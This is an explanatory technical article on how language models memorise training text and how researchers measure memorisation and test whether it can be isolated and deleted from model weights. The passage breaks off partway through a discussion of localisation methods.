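# Separating what a language model generalises from what it has memorised: how isolation is tested

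## How language models memorise text, and what it would mean to take it out

A large language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Developers train it on a very large collection of documents, mostly web pages, books and computer code, and the trained model can then write, translate, program and answer questions. Most of this ability is generalisation, meaning good prediction of text that the training collection did not contain. Models also memorise certain training documents, which they continue word for word when given the first words. Some researchers are trying to separate generalisation from memorisation, so that a developer could delete a memorised document from a model and keep whatever general skill the model gained from it.

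### Tokens, loss and weights

A model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. Training repeats one task billions of times: given the tokens so far, assign a probability to every token that could come next. The loss measures how badly this went. For a single token it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually followed, and for a longer text it is the average over all the tokens. Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, use the standard formula, which for a text of M tokens comes to

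$$L = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{t=1}^{M} \ln p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Loss calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. A loss of 1.5 nats per token means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of e^−1.5, or about 0.22, which is respectable among tens of thousands of candidates. A loss of 0.01 means a probability of about 0.99. The difference compounds over a passage of 50 tokens. At 1.5 nats per token, the whole passage has a probability of about 3 in 10^33. At 0.01, it has a probability of about 0.61, and every token in it must have a probability above one half, because a single token at or below that would add at least 0.69 nats, more than the passage's total of 0.5. A program that always picks the most likely next token will therefore reproduce the passage exactly.

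The model calculates these probabilities using adjustable numbers called weights. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers with two parts each. The attention part carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) part processes each position separately. It multiplies the list of numbers that represents the position by one table of weights to get a longer list of hidden values, applies a simple non-linear function to these, and multiplies the result by a second table to return to the original length. Each hidden value is a neuron. Its row in the first table determines when it is active, and its column in the second determines what it then adds to the output. Setting the neuron to zero removes that contribution and changes nothing else directly, which makes neurons convenient units for deletion. In *Memorization Sinks*,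 Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) chose to collect memorised text in MLP neurons because earlier work had found that MLP layers matter for storing it.

Training starts from random weights. For each batch of text, the training program calculates the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss on that batch would rise as each weight increased. It then moves all the weights a little in the opposite direction. This is one gradient step, and a full run takes many thousands of them. The program never stores documents separately. Hartmann, Suri and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *SoK*, an early survey of memorisation, that any information a model retains about its training data has to be somewhere in the weights, mixed in with everything else.

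The main training run, on the large collection, is called pretraining. Fine-tuning follows, with more gradient steps on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as prompts paired with good answers. Fine-tuning can also remove a memorised text from a model's ordinary output, or bring it back.

### Why repeated documents stick

A gradient step on a document lowers the model's loss on that document. Part of the change also lowers the loss on other text, because the document shares its grammar and much of its vocabulary with the rest of the training data. Another part helps only with that document, and thousands of later steps on other text can undo it unless the document appears again.

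Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, measured these opposing effects in Pythia, a family of models with public training data and public snapshots from throughout training. At each snapshot they simulated a gradient step and calculated how much of the resulting change in a sequence's loss came from the sequence itself and how much from other text. For sequences that had occurred more than five times and that the finished model could recite, updates from other text pushed the loss back up from early in training onwards, so each repeat had to lower it again. For memorised sequences that had occurred five times or fewer, updates from other text were on average close to neutral, which would explain how the model retained them with so few repeats. The samples are small, at 32 sequences per group, and the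 gradient steps are simulated, but the results fit those of experiments in which researchers control the repetition themselves.

Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, trained models of 1 and 8 billion weights on 100 or 500 billion tokens. They first inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into the training text between 0 and 256 times, assigning the number of copies at random. The models memorised more when there were more copies, but less when the same number of copies was in the larger collection, so memorisation depends on how frequent a text is relative to the rest of the training data. Memorisation also depended on timing. When the insertions stopped after the first quarter of training, the finished 1-billion-weight model had not memorised them. Insertions confined to the last quarter left more memorised text than insertions spread over the whole run.

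Stopping training early enough to avoid most memorisation would also leave a model with little grasp of English. By step 10,000, a small fraction of the way through training, Pythia's top prediction was already correct for more than 80 per cent of the tokens in the sequences that Eichin and colleagues knew it would end up memorising. Its score on a test of basic grammar first levelled off at about the same time.

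### Privacy, copyright and test scores

Memorised personal data can leak. Wei and colleagues put made-up biographies into training data of 100 billion tokens. With 16 copies of a biography in the data, an attacker who already had most of it could infer the missing details from the larger model with close to 100 per cent accuracy. An attacker who had only the name did much worse.

How much copyrighted text a model memorises varies widely. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books and found that most models had not memorised most of the books, in whole or in part. But they could extract nearly all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B using only the book's first few words. Courts disagree about whether a model's weights can contain a copy under copyright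 law. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* (Meese, 2025) reports that the Munich court ruled in November 2025 that song lyrics memorised in OpenAI's models were reproductions inside the model itself, as well as in its answers. An appeal was still pending in July 2026, according to *KI-Urteil* (2026), an article on the German music site laut.de. The High Court in London took the opposite view of an image generator's weights within days of the Munich decision, according to The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright*. If the Munich view prevails, filtering the lyrics from a model's answers will not be enough, and developers will need a way to remove them from the weights.

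Memorisation also distorts test scores, though less visibly. Wei and colleagues found that a single copy of a test question in the training data could raise accuracy on several standard benchmarks, the question sets that researchers use to compare models. Accuracy on questions from the same benchmarks that were kept out of the training data improved little or not at all, and on one benchmark, WinoGrande, it fell. The higher scores therefore came from recalling the questions seen in training.

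### The price of showing everything once

If repetition causes memorisation, removing repeated text from the training data should reduce it. This is called deduplication, and Gan, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, describe it as standard practice that improves generalisation as well as reducing memorisation. Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in their survey *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs*, cite a 2022 experiment in which a model trained on the original data produced ten times as much memorised text as models trained on deduplicated data. Deduplication has few drawbacks for ordinary web text, because each copy removed makes room for a document that the model has not trained on yet.

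Text in small languages is scarce, and so is good mathematical or medical writing. When no new documents of these kinds are available, developers must either train on the same ones again or give the model less text of that kind. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) gives encyclopedic text as an example of a source that developers repeat more often than web pages because there is less of it.

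Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, put a number on the first option. Let U be the number of distinct tokens and D the number of tokens processed in training, repeats included. After the repeated run they look up how many tokens of entirely fresh text, U_eq, would have given the same loss on held-out text, which is text from the same source that they kept out of training. The value of a repeated token is then

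$$\eta = \frac{U_{\mathrm{eq}} - U}{D - U}$$

If a model trained twice on a billion tokens is as good as one trained once on 1.9 billion, the second pass was worth 900 million new tokens, or 0.9 new tokens per repeated token. In the experiments, this value was between 0.87 and 1.02 for a second pass, practically as good as fresh text. Further passes were worth less, and the average value of the repeats fell to one half after four or five passes in models with little training text for their size, and after about ten in those with the most. With the smallest training budgets, models were no better at predicting new text after eight passes than after one, and sometimes worse.

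Those runs repeated the whole collection. In practice, developers repeat a scarce source and mix it with plentiful text that they use only once, which lets them repeat the scarce source far more times before the loss rises. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, trained more than 2,000 models on such mixtures, for example a small amount of German in a large amount of English. In the most favourable settings, the loss on held-out German kept falling for up to 15 or 20 repetitions before it rose. Li and colleagues found lower limits, about five passes for mathematics and fewer for code, Wikipedia and medical text. They also suggest, based on a simplified mathematical model, that the loss eventually rises because each further pass reduces the error from material not yet learned but increases the error from fitting quirks of the particular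 documents. The best number of passes is the point where the second effect begins to outweigh the first.

The evidence against showing every document only once has limits. The best number of repetitions depends on the setup, and most of the models tested are small, with fewer than a billion weights in the experiments of Sedova and colleagues. Repeating a source in a mixture also raises its share of the training text, so some of the gain comes from more training on German or mathematics. Fresh text is still better when it is available. Sedova and colleagues got better results by loosening a quality filter to admit more documents of slightly lower quality than by further repeating the best ones. These results also don't justify leaving accidental copies in web data, since Chai and Xiong found that the same amount of repetition does more harm when it is concentrated in fewer documents. Still,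 once a valuable source has run out, showing each document only once makes the model worse at predicting new text of that kind.

### Learning from a text and still being able to delete it

A developer may therefore want to show a scarce document several times for what it teaches, and still be able to delete it. Often the reason to delete it, such as a complaint or a court order, arises only after training. Ghosal and colleagues aimed to allow both the learning and the deletion. In their small-scale experiment, they repeated 100 short children's stories 128 times among 20,000 others. Under ordinary training, the model memorised the repeated stories, with its loss on them falling close to zero, and it also predicted new stories better than a model trained without them.

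Retraining from scratch without a document is the certain way to delete it, but this takes a full training run and also loses what the model learned from it. One approach that needs less computation is to edit the finished model, either by taking further gradient steps that raise the loss on the unwanted text or by looking for the neurons and weights responsible and switching them off. Xiong and colleagues cite an evaluation in which the gradient methods needed less than a hundred-thousandth of the computation of retraining, but they add that such methods don't formally guarantee that the text is gone. The alternative is to make later deletion easy by training the model so that whatever is specific to a document is stored in parts the developer has chosen in advance. Memorisation sinks, the method of Ghosal and colleagues, do this with neurons that switch on only for certain documents.

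A researcher who claims that a model has lost a memorised text but kept the skill it learned from it has to measure both in the same model after the deletion. Neither measurement is enough alone, because a model with all its weights set to zero has forgotten every document and an unedited model keeps all of its skill. Each measurement needs a standard for comparison. Suppose a memorised story has a loss of 0.01, and a model trained in the same way without that story gives it a loss of 1.5. Deletion should bring the loss back to about 1.5. If it stops at 0.5, some of the story is probably still there. If it rises to 8, the model predicts the story far worse than a story it never trained on, which also reveals that the story was in the training data. The model has to stay about as good at predicting new stories as the repeats had made it, or the developer might as well have deduplicated the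 training data. Even a loss of exactly 1.5 would not show whether the story had left the weights or had only become harder to retrieve.

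## Telling memorised text from text the model could have predicted

A model that continues a training document word for word may have memorised it, or the continuation may be so predictable that any good model would produce it. Anyone who wants to delete what a model memorised and keep its general skill has to tell these two cases apart.

### Word-for-word extraction

Researchers most often measure memorisation by extraction. They give the model the first tokens of a passage from its training data (the prefix) and check whether it produces the next ones (the suffix) exactly. The prefix and suffix are usually 50 tokens each. The test uses greedy decoding, which picks the model's most likely token at every step, so repeating it always gives the same result.

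A single token can determine whether a passage passes the extraction test. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, give an example from the 12-billion-weight Pythia model. The first 36 tokens of the suffix were all the model's top choice, but the 37th was its second choice, so greedy decoding took a different token there and diverged from the original. With the correct token in that position, greedy decoding would have reproduced the rest of the suffix. The passage therefore fails the test, although the model produces the whole suffix with a probability of 16.2 per cent when sampling from its 40 most likely tokens at each step. Averaged over the suffix's 50 tokens, that is a loss of about 0.04 nats per token, far below the loss on ordinary unseen prose.

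Sampling is also closer to how people use these models. The program draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so the same prompt can give many different continuations. If a single attempt produces the suffix with probability p_z, then n attempts produce it at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p_z)^n. Hayes and colleagues call a passage (n, p)-extractable if

$$1-(1-p_z)^n \ge p$$

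If p_z is 0.162, 17 attempts give a 95 per cent chance of producing the passage at least once. Researchers can calculate p_z without running any attempts, because it is the product of the passage's token probabilities, which the model computes in a single pass.

Pythia's training data included the Enron email collection. In a test on 10,000 of these emails, greedy decoding extracted 1.3 per cent from the 2.8-billion-weight model, while sampling could extract 9.04 per cent given enough attempts. Greedy decoding also misranked two similar models trained on the same collection. It extracted more from Pythia 1B than from GPT-Neo 1.3B, but GPT-Neo had the higher rate for any given number of sampled attempts. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026), a legal article, likewise reports that studies using greedy decoding miss much of the extractable text.

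This weakness is serious for a test of deletion. If an edit to the model only moved one token per passage from most likely to second most likely, it would bring the greedy extraction rate to zero and leave nearly everything else about the passages in the model. Hayes and colleagues also define a version that catches near-verbatim copies by accepting any output within a chosen number of edits of the original text. Calculating it exactly takes a lot of computation, because even a few permitted edits allow a huge number of variants.

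### How high a probability has to be

Given enough attempts, a model will produce almost any passage, including ones it never trained on. Hayes and colleagues checked for this by running their test on emails from a collection that was not in the training data. With 500,000 attempts per email, 0.3 per cent of the unseen emails could be extracted with 90 per cent probability, compared with 4.4 per cent of the training emails.

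In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) count a passage as memorised only if the model gives it a higher probability than it gives comparable text it cannot have memorised. They tested OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from that data and 5,000 from articles dated after the training data ends. With suffixes of 10 tokens, greedy decoding reproduced 7.54 per cent of the training passages and about 1.84 per cent of the unseen ones, so predictability explains about a quarter of the apparent memorisation. With 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74 and 0.04 per cent, and the single unseen passage that was reproduced contained text from the training data.

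In the probabilistic version, the researcher sets the threshold using the unseen passages. To wrongly flag no more than one unseen passage in 1,000 on average, the researcher ranks the 5,000 unseen passages by probability and counts a training passage as memorised only if its probability exceeds the fifth highest. This threshold was 0.95 for 10-token suffixes and about 9 in a million for 50-token suffixes, so a long passage can count as memorised even if the model would produce it only once in 100,000 attempts.

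Thresholds were even lower for whole books. Cooper and colleagues compared books in the training data of Llama 3.1 70B with later books by the same authors, which the model had not seen. For example, they paired *The Hunger Games* with *Sunrise on the Reaping*, after removing the later book's quotations from Poe's "The Raven", which the model would have known. In each pair, the highest probability the model gave to any 50-token suffix from the later book was between about 10^−27 and 10^−21, or a loss of roughly 1.0 to 1.2 nats per token. By this standard the model had memorised 68.5 per cent of *The Da Vinci Code*, though only 12.3 per cent was extractable word for word within 100,000 attempts per passage.

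Any realistic attempt at extraction would therefore miss most of the memorised text in that book. A developer could reduce the extraction rate to zero and still leave much of the book in the model. The threshold doesn't solve this, because it limits only false alarms. Cooper and colleagues point out that a passage below the threshold may still be in the model in a form that this prompt does not bring out.

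### Completing text that was never in the training data

In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 1.6 billion weights on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web text. They gave it the first 25 tokens of every document and found about 150,000 sequences for which it produced the next 25 exactly. They then deleted every exact copy of these sequences from the training data and trained a new model from scratch, which still completed about 40 per cent of them.

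The surviving sequences include descriptions of garden plants in a fixed format, surname pages from a genealogy site and citations generated by a study-guide site. Liu and colleagues found near-copies in the training data, missed by the filter, for every surviving sequence they searched for. A much stricter filter deleted any stretch of text that shared five consecutive tokens with one of the sequences. This removed nearly a third of the training data, and a model trained on the rest completed only about 1 per cent of the sequences. The sequences it still completed were mostly patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals.

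Software licences are another common case. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), which repeated the experiment on a 1-billion-weight OLMo 2 model, found many licences and other boilerplate among the texts the model had memorised. The rules of English don't determine the exact wording of a licence, whereas a counting sequence follows a rule that a model can learn, so removing copies of that particular sequence makes little difference. A model completes a licence because the training data contain a great many copies, and it would still do so if just one were deleted. Whether the licence counts as memorised therefore depends on whether "the text" means one copy or all of them. For a developer who has to delete a text, it must mean all of them, including near-copies.

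Researchers disagree about what extraction can prove because they define being in the training data differently. Liu and colleagues count a text as being in the training data if the two share a run of tokens of some fixed length. They conclude that, under this definition, a verbatim completion is not reliable evidence that the text was in the data. Cooper and colleagues reply that near-copies should also count, which would make the completions memorisation. The two groups largely agree on the facts, since Liu and colleagues themselves describe many of these sequences as effectively members of the training set. The wider definition is more useful for testing deletion, because a model can recover a text from copies that look very different from it.

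In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues took a recent text that the models could not have trained on, made up to 2,000 damaged versions by replacing tokens at random, and fine-tuned existing models on these. Even with half the tokens replaced in each version, a model of only 0.5 billion weights learned to complete the original word for word. The damage was in different places each time, so together the versions contained the whole text.

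Retraining a model without a document may not be enough to delete it, because the retrained model may still reproduce the document if near-copies stay in the training data. If a deletion method produced a model that behaved exactly like the retrained one, that model would reproduce the document too.

### Comparing models trained with and without the text

Counterfactual memorisation measures directly what a model gained from a document. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) define it in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* as

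$$\mathrm{mem}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{S\ni x}\big[M(A(S),x)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{S\not\ni x}\big[M(A(S),x)\big]$$

Here S is a random selection of the training documents, A(S) is a model trained on that selection, and M is the model's performance on document x. The first term is the average performance of models trained with x, and the second is the average for models trained without it. Zhang and colleagues measure performance as the share of tokens in x for which the model's top prediction is correct.

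Suppose models trained with a press release predict 95 per cent of its tokens correctly, and models trained without it predict 35 per cent. The press release scores 0.60, the difference between the two. A counting sequence that one group predicts with 99 per cent accuracy and the other with 98 per cent scores 0.01, although all the models can recite it. In a collection of news articles, Zhang and colleagues found a score of 0.65 for a press release in capital letters and 0.04 for automatically generated reports on stock options, which differ from one another only in the company and the figures.

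A single unusual token lowers this measure only slightly. The model receives the true preceding tokens at every position, so one wrong prediction does not cause later ones. The passage that Pythia failed to reproduce because of its 37th token would have an accuracy of 49 out of 50.

The measure requires training many models because training involves chance. Two models, one trained with a document and one without it, also differ for unrelated reasons, and those differences can be larger than the document's effect. For each collection they studied, Zhang and colleagues therefore trained 400 models of about 112 million weights, each on a random quarter of some 2 million documents. Each document was in the training data of about 100 models and missing from that of about 300. The same 400 models gave a score for every document, and the ranking of documents was already fairly stable with 96 models.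 *TRAP* (2026) shows that a single pair of models trained on a random split of the data gives a score that is correct on average but noisy.

Among the news articles with near-copies, those with more near-copies tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of −0.39. Leaving out one article makes little difference when several others like it stay in. The score therefore tends to be low for the kind of text that is easiest to extract. This is fine if the aim is to find rare information, as it was for Zhang and colleagues, but it would be misleading in a test of deletion. For that test, the researcher should include or exclude all copies of a text together. A widely copied licence would then get a high score, while a counting sequence would still get a low one.

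### A comparison that needs only one model

Training hundreds of extra models is out of the question for a large commercial system. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026) propose a substitute in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*. They compare the probability of a suffix after its own prefix with its probability in general. For a prefix p and a suffix s, the passage counts as memorised if

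$$P(s\mid p)>m \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{P(s\mid p)}{P(s)}>n$$

The threshold m ensures that the suffix is likely enough to leak, and n ensures that this prefix makes the suffix much more likely than usual. To estimate P(s), Tiwari and colleagues put 5,000 random passages from the training data in front of the suffix, one at a time, and average the probabilities.

Their example is a model that continues "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe". Suppose the model gives the name a probability of 0.2 here. If it gives the name a probability of 0.1 after an average passage, the ratio between the two is only 2, and the name is just common. If the probability after an average passage is 0.0001, the ratio is 2,000, and the model has learned a link between this sentence and this name.

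In tests on two families of models from Meta, LLaMA and OPT, between 55 and 90 per cent of the sequences counted as memorised under the extraction test failed the new test. The highest figures were for suffixes of only four tokens, many of them the names of well-known people and places. To see whether the ratio tracks counterfactual memorisation, Tiwari and colleagues chose 50 Wikipedia passages and, for each one, trained a separate small model without it. The correlation between the two scores was 0.71, which is high enough for a rough ranking but leaves about half of the variation in one score unexplained by the other.

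The ratio is a poor test of memorisation for text that is predictable only from what comes before it. Few passages lead to "XIV, XV, XVI", so its general probability is tiny, but after "XI, XII, XIII" its probability is close to 1. The ratio is therefore enormous, although the model is only counting. The second half of a licence has a high ratio for the same reason. Tiwari and colleagues set the threshold n by averaging the ratio over suffixes that models are known to predict easily, and including many counting sequences would raise it. But the result then depends on which suffixes are included, and they warn that the threshold does not guarantee any fixed rate of false positives. They also recalculate it for every model. Someone comparing a model before and after a deletion would have to use the same threshold for both, or the number of passages counted as memorised could change just because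 the threshold did.

### Counting memorised information in bits

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) instead measures how much shorter a text becomes when a program compresses it with the model's help. The program can give short codes to tokens the model considers likely and long codes to unlikely ones, and anyone with the same model can decode the result. The length of the code in bits is close to −log₂ p(x), where p(x) is the probability the model gives the whole text. This is the text's total loss, converted from nats to bits. A passage of 50 tokens with a loss of 1.5 nats per token takes about 108 bits. At 0.01 nats per token it takes less than one bit, because almost everything needed to reconstruct the passage is already in the model.

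Some of that information is general knowledge of the language. To take it out, Morris and colleagues use a reference model that stands for what can be predicted without memorising. They call the rest unintended memorisation, which they estimate as

$$\mathrm{mem}_U(x)=\log_2\frac{\max\{p_{\text{model}}(x),\,p_{\text{ref}}(x)\}}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}$$

If a 50-token passage has a loss of 1.5 nats per token in the reference model and 0.01 in the model under test, the model under test has memorised about 107 bits of it. The comparison with the reference model keeps text that a model could have worked out from being counted as memorised. For example, the value of 2^100 has 31 digits and looks memorised, but if the reference model can work it out, the score is close to zero.

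The result depends heavily on the choice of reference model. In their text experiments, Morris and colleagues used reference models trained on a larger collection that included the training data of the model under test, so a passage that both models had memorised would count as general knowledge. For a test of deletion, the reference has to be a model that did not train on the text. Zhang and colleagues' measure has the same structure, and Morris and colleagues describe it as a case of their own definition in which the reference is another model of the same family.

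They also used the method to estimate how much a model can memorise in total. They trained small transformers on sequences of 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries exactly 11 bits, and the sequences contain no pattern to generalise from, so any improvement in prediction must be memorisation. As the number of sequences grew, the total memorised rose and then levelled off at a limit roughly proportional to the number of weights, about 3.6 bits per weight. Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight.

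The figure varies between experiments. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed the same procedure with random labels and found about 0.78 bits per weight in small transformers. Still, the figure gives a sense of scale. A 200-token story with a loss of 1.5 nats per token contains about 430 bits that a model without it would lack. At 3.6 bits per weight, storing them would take about 120 weights, and a single MLP neuron in a model of moderate size has more than a thousand. Capacity is therefore unlikely to stop a developer from confining a few stories to a few neurons. The calculation does not show where ordinary training puts the information, which may be spread thinly over the whole model.

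Morris and colleagues also found that extraction can fail to detect memorisation of an average text. They trained models on web text with repeats removed. Models trained on a small collection could complete every training sequence from its first 32 tokens. As the collection grew, the completion rate fell almost to the rate for unseen sequences, and Morris and colleagues attribute the remaining completions to generalisation. Cooper and colleagues again object that the unseen sequences may have had near-copies in the training data. Either way, the result applies to text that appears once in a large collection, while the main concern in isolation is documents repeated many times.

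### Which measure to start from

The measures differ greatly in what they require.

| Measure | Needed besides the model and the text | Extra models to train |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction, greedy or probabilistic | Nothing | None |
| Extraction with a calibrated threshold | Unseen text of the same kind | None |
| Prior-aware metric | Random passages from the training data | None |
| Unintended memorisation in bits | A reference model | One, unless a suitable model exists |
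| Counterfactual memorisation | The training data | 400 in the original study; one for a chosen set of texts |

Extraction takes little enough compute to run on every model, and with a calibrated threshold it can show that memorised text is still there, but not that it is gone. The prior-aware metric is useful for choosing which passages to examine when retraining the model is impractical, but its treatment of counting sequences and licences makes it a weak basis for a claim about isolation.

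The best starting point is the counterfactual comparison, measured in loss instead of accuracy. If the probability of the right token falls from 0.99 to 0.60, it remains the top prediction, so accuracy stays the same, but loss rises. Subtracting the model's loss on a text from the loss of a model trained without that text gives the same quantity as Morris and colleagues' measure, apart from the units, as long as the result is positive. Their formula replaces negative results with zero, which would hide a deletion that left the model worse at predicting the text than a model never trained on it.

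This comparison takes far fewer models in an isolation experiment than the 400 that Zhang and colleagues needed to score each of 2 million documents separately. The researchers choose the texts themselves, say 100 stories, and can train one model with all of them and one without any. Averaging over the stories removes much of the noise, and repeating both runs a few times would show how much of the difference is due to chance.

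If researchers choose at random which stories to include in training, as with the passages in the Hubble models, they can estimate the average effect from a single model by comparing its loss on the stories it trained on with its loss on those left out. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) suggests a similar shortcut for individual strings, which is to compare each string's loss with the loss on held-out strings of similar frequency. This works when the strings are alike. Real stories vary in difficulty, so a loss of 1.2 nats may be normal for a simple story but a sign of remaining memorisation in a harder one. To judge a particular story, researchers still need a model that never trained on it.

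## Whether ordinary training stores memorised text separately

The difference in loss between a model and its reference model shows how much of a text the model has memorised, but not where in the weights that information is stored. A developer can delete the text without retraining only if some part of the model contains that information and little else. Ordinary training has no step for isolating information this way. Researchers have looked for such parts anyway, and their results conflict.

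### Two conditions for isolation

Take a known part P of a model, which may be a set of neurons or a set of individual weights. P isolates a memorised text if two conditions hold:

1. P holds everything that the model memorised of the text.
2. P holds nothing that general ability needs.

Researchers test such claims by ablation, which means switching off the chosen neurons or weights, usually by setting them to zero, and measuring what changes. Let θ be the model, θ∖P the same model with P switched off, and θ_ref a reference model. For a memorised text x and held-out text V, isolation requires

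$$L(\theta_{\setminus P},x)\approx L(\theta_{\text{ref}},x)\qquad\text{and}\qquad L(\theta_{\setminus P},V)\approx L(\theta,V)$$

In the earlier example, the memorised story has a loss of 0.01 in the model and 1.5 in a reference model. If the model's loss on new stories is 1.6, ablating P could have several results.

| Loss on the memorised story | Loss on new stories | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.6 | Consistent with isolation |
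| 0.6 | 1.6 | Some of the story is outside P |
| 1.5 | 2.1 | General ability also uses P |

Even the result in the top row is not proof, because the story may only have become harder to retrieve. The test also requires knowing which weights make up P, and a story could be stored in its own weights without anyone being able to identify them. If a search for P fails, either no such part exists or the search was not good enough.

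Localisation means finding the parts of a model that matter for producing a memorised text. It is a weaker claim than isolation because those parts need not store the whole text or be used only for that text. If recall depends on a neuron that responds to a passage's opening words, ablating that neuron stops the passage from appearing but leaves the weights that determine the later words unchanged. The same neuron may also be useful for ordinary text.

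Memorised text can be isolated even if reciting it depends on general ability. Reciting a story takes grammar, so damaging a model's grammar will spoil the recitation. But grammar is not part of what the model memorised, which includes only the information about the story that a reference model lacks, and a reference model has grammar too. Isolation fails when general ability depends on the weights that hold the extra information.

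### Small sets of neurons and weights that stop recall

Early evidence that memorisation depends on a few neurons came from image classifiers. In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) trained networks to classify small images after randomly changing 10 per cent of the training labels to wrong ones. A network can only learn a wrong label by memorising it. For each of 1,000 mislabelled and 1,000 correctly labelled images, they switched off neurons one at a time, starting with the most important, until the network's answer changed. This took 5.1 neurons on average for a mislabelled image and 15.7 for a correctly labelled one. Switching off the neurons for a mislabelled image also reduced accuracy on the other training images less than switching off those for a correctly labelled one.

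The neurons were in many layers. In another experiment, Maini and colleagues reset a single layer to its random starting weights and retrained it on only the correctly labelled images, keeping the other layers fixed. For most layers, the network again gave nearly all the mislabelled images their wrong labels, although the retrained layer had never been trained on them. The other layers therefore held enough information to reproduce the wrong labels, and resetting one layer would not have removed it.

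They also found that a change to training can direct memorisation to chosen neurons, an idea later used for text in memorisation sinks. Ablating those neurons cut accuracy on the mislabelled images from 99.3 to 3.1 per cent and raised accuracy on new images from 79.3 to 82.7 per cent. However, a wrong label is about as easy to separate as memorised information can be, because it contradicts what the network learns from all the other images, whereas a memorised story shares its grammar and much of its vocabulary with other stories. The predicted label also changes as soon as another class scores higher, which can happen long before all the information about the old label is gone.

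Huang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Neuron-Level Differentiation of Memorization and Generalization in Large Language Models*, looked for a similar division in language models. In one task, a model learned to add four numbers, but whenever the last two were one of ten special pairs, such as 91 and 497, the training answer was a fixed random code. In the other, the training data always linked a name to one colour, while the text of the question implied a different one. After training, the model sometimes gave the memorised answer and sometimes the correct one. The researchers collected pairs of nearly identical prompts that led to different kinds of answer, and compared each neuron's average activity between the two. The differences were largest in clusters of neurons in the later layers.

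Shifting the activity of these neurons could change the answer. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that Huang, Fu and colleagues trained from scratch, this turned memorised answers on the colour task into correct ones in 83.7 per cent of cases. The opposite shift produced the memorised answer in only 35.8 per cent. The neurons influence which answer the model gives, but they may do so by selecting between two answers computed elsewhere. The study also defines memorisation as repeating a trained answer that is wrong in context, which is quite different from reciting a passage.

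Eichin and colleagues studied text that Pythia had memorised in its original training. They simulated gradient steps to find how much each weight contributes to lowering the loss on a memorised sequence. They then zeroed the weights that contributed most and checked whether the model could still continue the sequences for 32 tokens. In the 1-billion-weight model, zeroing about 2 in every 100,000 weights was enough to stop the model from doing so. The loss on sequences that the model had not memorised changed by less than 0.1 nats. Other Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion weights gave similar results.

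The small number of weights and the small side effect are the best evidence here that memorised text is separable in ordinary language models. But a 0.1-nat rise in loss would increase perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) by about 10 per cent, so the side effect may not be negligible. The ranking also had to leave out the input embeddings, the table that converts each token to a list of numbers. When they were included, the loss on other text worsened at the same rate as the recitation.

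It is also doubtful that the zeroed weights stored the text. Training on the memorised sequences affected the MLP parts most, but most of the zeroed weights were in the attention parts. Each attention part has several heads, which work in parallel and have their own weights. In models of up to 1 billion weights, Eichin and colleagues could stop the recitation by changing a single head. A head that matters for so many unrelated sequences seems more likely to be a step in recall than the place where their wording is stored. The extraction test can't distinguish these possibilities, since one changed token is enough to fail it.

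In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026), Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro also target attention heads. They looked for heads that a model could do without, rather than heads involved in memorisation, by learning an on/off setting for each head that kept the loss on a text benchmark from rising. In GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights, they switched off 729 of the 1,200 heads. The number of memorised sequences the model could complete from 32 tokens fell from 5,540 to 473, and perplexity on the benchmark improved from 10.08 to 9.16. Switching off 729 heads at random reduced the number of sequences further, to 330, but raised perplexity to 146.82, so a low count alone may only mean that the model is broken.

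When Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro used a different benchmark, the procedure selected a different set of 558 heads to remove, and the count fell to 1,133. Because different sets work, they conclude that memorisation is spread across the attention heads. The pruned model still treated memorised text differently from other text. They measured the gap between the scores of its two most likely next tokens, which indicates how strongly it favours one continuation. The average gap on memorised sequences fell from 7.68 to 3.86, but on other sequences it was 1.76. This would be expected if pruning had weakened recall without removing the text, and they warn that sampling or longer prompts might still recover it. The perplexity result is for the benchmark that guided the pruning, and other abilities could have suffered more.

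### Neurons that several memorised texts share

All these experiments assume that the search procedure picks out the right neurons or weights. *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?* (Chang, Thomason and Jia, 2023) tested this assumption in two ways.

For the first, they used 156 sentences defining things that became well known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus, which the models' training data did not cover. For each sentence, they chose a small share of the MLP neurons at random and fine-tuned only those neurons' output weights until the loss fell below 0.05, so they knew which neurons held the new text. They then tested whether five localisation methods could identify those neurons.

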